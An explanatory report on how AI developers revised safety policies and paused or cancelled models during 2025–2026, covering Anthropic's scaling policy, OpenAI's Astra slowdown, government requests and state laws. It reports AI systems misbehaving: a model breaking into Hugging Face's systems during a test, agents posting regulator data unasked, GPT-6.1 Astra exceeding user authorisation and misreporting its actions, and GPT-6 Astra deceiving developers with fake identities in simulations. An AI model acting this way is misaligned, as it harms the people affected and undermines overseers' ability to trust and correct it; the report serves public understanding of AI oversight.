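In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time. The same month it narrowed their security requirements, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an expert employee trying to steal a model. The company reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by one of the few employees capable of it would add little. The argument is plausible, but relaxing the standard just as it took effect was likely to make people doubt the company's motives.

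Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under earlier versions of the policy, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the second standard on its own.

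One reason Anthropic gave was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This weakens the argument that automated tests can replace slow ones, because the quick tests in biology had stopped being informative.

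Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and now prioritised competitiveness and growth. It said one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic referred more bluntly to "heightened competition".

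Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the argument behind these reasons. It says that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 3% if a careless company leads the field, 2% if a careful company leads without pausing, and 1% if the careful company pauses to improve its safeguards and still leads. If the careful company does not pause, it has a 70% chance of leading, and the total risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 3%, or 2.3%. If it pauses and has a chance q of leading afterwards, the risk is

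q × 1% + (1 − q) × 3%

This is lower than 2.3% whenever q is above 35%. A pause that reduced the company's chance of leading from 70% to 40% would still make the world safer, but one that reduced it to 30% would not. The argument can therefore hold for a long pause but not for a short one. Anthropic, which makes the argument, would also lose money by pausing, and it acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

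The policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. The table shows the situations the policy lists, then one it leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
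| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

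Commercial pressure would be strongest in the last situation. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause. It used some of that freedom in November, when it delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A company can evidently delay a model without having promised to, but a written promise gives employees and outsiders something to cite when executives do not want to delay.

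The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's defence is that it changed the rules openly and before its models had reached the policy's higher levels. It could have kept the promise and defined those levels so loosely that it would never have to stop. That would have attracted less criticism but been less honest.

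In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals that it grades itself on. The goals are not binding, but they can be demanding. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Publishing goals rewards the staff who meet them, much as publishing a benchmark score does. It cannot replace a rule about when to stop, because a company can meet every goal and still release a model that it does not understand well enough.

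Google DeepMind, whose first framework resembled the other two, had already written in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By then or soon after, all three companies had rules that referred to their competitors, so each could cite the others' caution, or lack of it, as a reason for its own.

### OpenAI's second rewrite

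In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework again, after new information about danger rather than a competitor's launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability.

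According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required new monitoring when it trains its most capable models. Programs examine the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this adds roughly 20% to the computing required, so a 50-day training run would take about 60 days on the same machines. Before July, an engineer would have struggled to justify that much extra computing to watch for an escape that had never happened.

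Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had weakened its safety staff in the meantime. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI responded that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

By late September OpenAI was still working on the new rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described checks during research, during use inside the company and at public release.

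Continuous checking of this kind is the companies' best answer to complaints about short pre-launch tests. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so even six months of testing before its launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Engineers are also more likely to fix a problem they hear about early, as they were at Facebook. If a company has tested a model throughout development, a final week of testing may be enough to confirm what it already knows.

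Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has replaced a long final test with continuous testing or just shortened the test, because in both cases they see only a short gap between the finished model and its launch. A company could show which it did by publishing when each test took place, which version of the model it covered and what the staff changed as a result. Continuous testing also spreads responsibility over many small decisions, whereas in a final review a named person must approve or refuse the release.

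## AI companies that delayed or restricted models

AI companies have also held models back, most often by releasing them in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

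By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay had worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. Two recent Brown University graduates had also trained a model of the same size and published it in August, so for the last part of the delay people could get a similar model elsewhere.

### Selected customers first

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, only to technology and cybersecurity companies it had picked, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios thought no AI company had launched a new model this way before, although in 2020 OpenAI had opened GPT-3 only to applicants it approved. A restricted release gives defenders some time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

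Early customers also test a model on a scale that its makers cannot match. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If a model has a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks, testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Early customers who run a million tasks should see it about ten times. If the company released the model to everyone and people gave it 100 million tasks a day, the fault would appear about a thousand times on the first day. This calculation applies to the model's own mistakes, but a preview among trusted security firms is a poor test of misuse, because those firms will not try to defraud anyone.

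A company can also limit a new model to its own staff at first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that worked on long tasks without help. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, added monitoring, and let some staff use the model again. This is how staged deployment should work, and it shows that a model can pass its tests and still misbehave in ordinary use.

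On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the US government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of partners. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

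OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had recently imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. OpenAI therefore had some idea of what could happen if it refused. According to The Information, Altman also told staff that the preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. If he was right, the government had made the safety step the quickest route to a wide release.

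GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, but outsiders can hardly judge whether these made the model safer. OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, and AInauten's *OpenAI will delay GPT-5.6 after Trump administration request* warned that it could turn into an informal licensing system. Companies on good terms with officials might then get access first.

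### OpenAI's slowdown

In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family that officials had just cleared. The preview could hardly have prevented this, because it covered customers' use of the finished product, while OpenAI had lowered the model's safeguards for the test. The table shows what OpenAI did over the following months.

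| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| July | Pauses research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Pauses some work on Astra, an unreleased model |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Pauses training of its latest models again |
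| 28 September | Confirms that it has dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August decision followed OpenAI's safety framework, under which a model has Critical hacking ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 6 August and announced it the next day.

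OpenAI slowed down Astra before it had proof that the model was dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, reported that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty about biological weapons and had cited it as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. When test results are ambiguous, a company can treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise or as acceptable until tests show a danger, and the choice matters more as tests become less conclusive.

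The pause covered only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and postponed its largest training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave priority to moving its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems.

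OpenAI also changed its procedures so that staff are supposed to pause an activity if monitoring raises a top-priority alarm and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, unlike at Challenger's launch.

The delay to customers was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra no more than five weeks after announcing the restrictions. Its Sol and Luna models followed later in September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the pace "breakneck". Five weeks may have been long enough to secure a model's test environment, but it would not have been enough for the slow laboratory studies that Anthropic struggled to finish in time.

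On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer unaided, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it paused training again. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case agents had found public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. The agents did not appear to have disclosed anything confidential. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

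That is a weak condition for restarting, because OpenAI did not say which safeguards it needed or how well they had to work, so outsiders had no specific result to look for. By contrast, a surgeon in the 1890s who suspected that the sterilising equipment was failing could stop operating until the laboratory grew no bacteria from the dressings.

### The model that failed

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Japan Today).

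GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two tests of alignment, or how well a model does what its makers and users intend. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, one tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model did not check back for further directions. The two faults are worse together because a user who could correct an agent that oversteps may never find out if it hides what it did.

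A software company can detect this kind of decline far more easily than a surgeon could. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model overstepped in 2% of tasks and the new one in 3%. By the earlier sample-size formula, testers would need about 3,800 tasks for each model, or 7,600 in all, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A surgeon doing 200 operations a year would need 38 years to collect that many cases, but a company can run the tasks in days. The result would still measure only behaviour in a test, not how much harm the model would have done to customers.

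Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by the two faults, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem.

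Barez's warning matters because OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). The best evidence that the problem is gone would be good results on tests that were not used to correct it.

GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that had scored better, stayed on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but the institute remained concerned because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. Jackson (2026) cites these results in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* as a reminder that released models carry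 risks too. If a company requires each new model only to match the previous one, a new model can have the same weaknesses and still be approved.

### Why OpenAI held back

The most obvious explanation for the slowdown is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI cited when it tightened its research systems. Anthropic also paused some training after its own incidents in July. Both companies changed their practices within weeks of these failures, whereas American surgery changed little after President Garfield's death. One reason may be that the companies could trace the failures to particular models and test environments, while Garfield's doctors could still argue about what had killed him.

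OpenAI restricted Astra because of a test result and a rule it had first published in December 2023. Astra had no part in the break-in, so that visible failure does not fully explain the restriction. Without the rule, staff would have had to argue from scratch that the result justified a delay. But the rule alone might not have been enough. No earlier model had come this close to the Critical level, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have applied the rule as strictly had there been no break-in that summer.

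An earlier failure may help to explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, the company committed to letting behavioural problems, including deception, block a launch. Seventeen months later, deception contributed to the cancellation. The commitment was general, and OpenAI did not publish a threshold that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet, so the decision still depended heavily on the judgment of Jain and her colleagues.

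Government pressure explains the events of June much better than those of the later months. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House in August that it would delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Congress was more hostile. A bill introduced in July would require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, according to Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra three days before Senator Bernie Sanders made a threat on 10 August that TechSpot speculated might have influenced the company.

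OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. It and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have been very expensive. The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents that dated from the summer, which suggests that publicity played a part, although the company may only just have understood what had happened. But Jackson notes that investors were reacting badly to talk of danger, and that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have dropped a model the day before its annual developer conference.

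OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who thought that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. They may have had various reasons, but a company that depends on a few hundred scarce experts has to take the possibility of more departures seriously.

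A shortage of computers may have made pausing less expensive for OpenAI, because machines that are not training a new model can sometimes serve customers instead. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for pausing, and its new monitoring also used computing power.

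These explanations overlap, and one company's decisions over five months are too little evidence to show how much each mattered. The rule written in advance is the strongest explanation for the August decision, because it specified both the danger and the response before anyone had built Astra. For the other decisions, the July break-in probably did the most to change what executives were willing to delay.

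### Rivals and the cost of waiting alone

Some outsiders thought the slowdown would achieve little. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), Nick Mo, who runs a security company, said that criminals were already using freely available models with similar abilities, so restricting legitimate customers would only make it harder for them to defend themselves. His argument is strongest for models that are no better than the freely available ones. If Astra really could break into well-defended systems on its own, keeping it from attackers for even a few weeks would have had some value.

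Anthropic's public position was hard to follow. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Both statements about pausing could be true, since a pause to repair safeguards differs from a pause because safeguards are not enough. But anyone who relied on the first statement would have thought Anthropic was continuing as usual.

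Rivals also kept launching products. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost the same as its predecessor and worked at least 30% faster. Anthropic gave it hacking safeguards previously reserved for stronger models, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These launches show that OpenAI's caution in September did not lead the whole industry to stop releasing models, though frequent releases do not prove careless testing, particularly if each model differs little from the last.

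According to Siddiqui, Altman discussed with staff in September whether OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

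On 30 November OpenAI proposed common rules for AI developers. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that its own pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a company holding back alone can fall behind its rivals. With shared rules, each company would know what its rivals had to do.

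One possible measure for the thresholds is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each successive piece of a text the probability pᵢ, then over N pieces

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ]

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces of text. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. The measure is precise and takes little compute, but companies could compare results only if they used the same text and divided it into pieces in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI sensibly proposed using perplexity alongside other tests.

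The proposal did not specify the first threshold or what a company would have to show to pass the check. It also comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in what its rivals are allowed to do. But a limit on absolute ability would restrict the leading companies first, so it would not simply protect OpenAI from companies behind it. Like the anaesthetists' national standards, it would apply to everyone at once.

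### Three dismissals

Jain's public role and the number of senior people who signed the letter suggest that safety work had gained standing at OpenAI by September. On 9 October, however, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

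OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

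Both accounts could be partly right. A company that shares unreleased models with outside testers needs rules about what staff may tell them, and an employee can break such a rule with good intentions. But outside testers are most useful when staff can tell them about problems that the company has not chosen to disclose. Without seeing the messages, nobody outside the company can judge whether the three went beyond reasonable limits.

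In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues conclude that contact with an evaluator can get them fired, they will say less, even if OpenAI acted fairly. Signing the letter *Pacing the Frontier* carried much less risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. The two events suggest that staff could safely support caution in general, but it remains unclear how far an individual could go in raising a particular problem outside the company.

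The case is too small to show whether careful work leads to promotion or trouble at AI companies. A better test would compare the careers of everyone who raised a serious concern with those of similar colleagues over several years. Companies have the records needed but little reason to publish them.

### Rules from outside

John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that AI companies had repeatedly shown that outsiders could not simply trust them to do the right thing. Jackson similarly argued that OpenAI had probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to make it. A company that holds back a model may face closer competition soon afterward.

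On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

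The companies therefore must choose auditors before they know the minimum standards. That could work if the auditors spend the first weeks learning how each company operates. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and may prefer one who is easy to satisfy. An audit would matter more if insurers or investors relied on it, as malpractice insurers came to rely on anaesthetists' monitoring.

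Three states have made some steps compulsory. The table combines details from The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
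| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

In May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices matched California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI added that its existing framework remained the foundation and went beyond current legal requirements in some respects. The law may therefore have changed OpenAI's conduct little, though it would make the framework harder to withdraw altogether. The law's protection for whistleblowers is the part most relevant to the October dispute, but it concerns reports of serious danger, and OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling information.

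The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for even the smallest company covered. In the earlier example, a full test cost $5 million and convincing paperwork cost $500,000. Even if inspectors caught every offender, paperwork plus a $1 million fine would cost $1.5 million, far less than the test. Public embarrassment might deter a company more than the fine, and the duty to report incidents quickly makes embarrassment more likely.

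Reporting rules also help uncover harm that victims cannot trace to an AI system. If companies report incidents in the same form, regulators can pool the reports and look for common causes, as the anaesthetists did with insurers' files. The three laws do much less to settle when a company should delay a model, since they mostly require it to state its rules and report what went wrong.

Companies that try to settle the question together take a legal risk, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, even for a purpose they consider good. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The companies have a fairly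 good defence, because they paused at different times, for different lengths and after different incidents, and kept releasing models in between. That defence would weaken if they coordinated more closely, as their own staff had asked them to.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify whether companies may share test results, agree on a common threshold or promise one another to delay models. Sharing test results is much easier to defend than promising to delay, because a company that learns of a danger from a rival's tests still decides for itself whether to wait.
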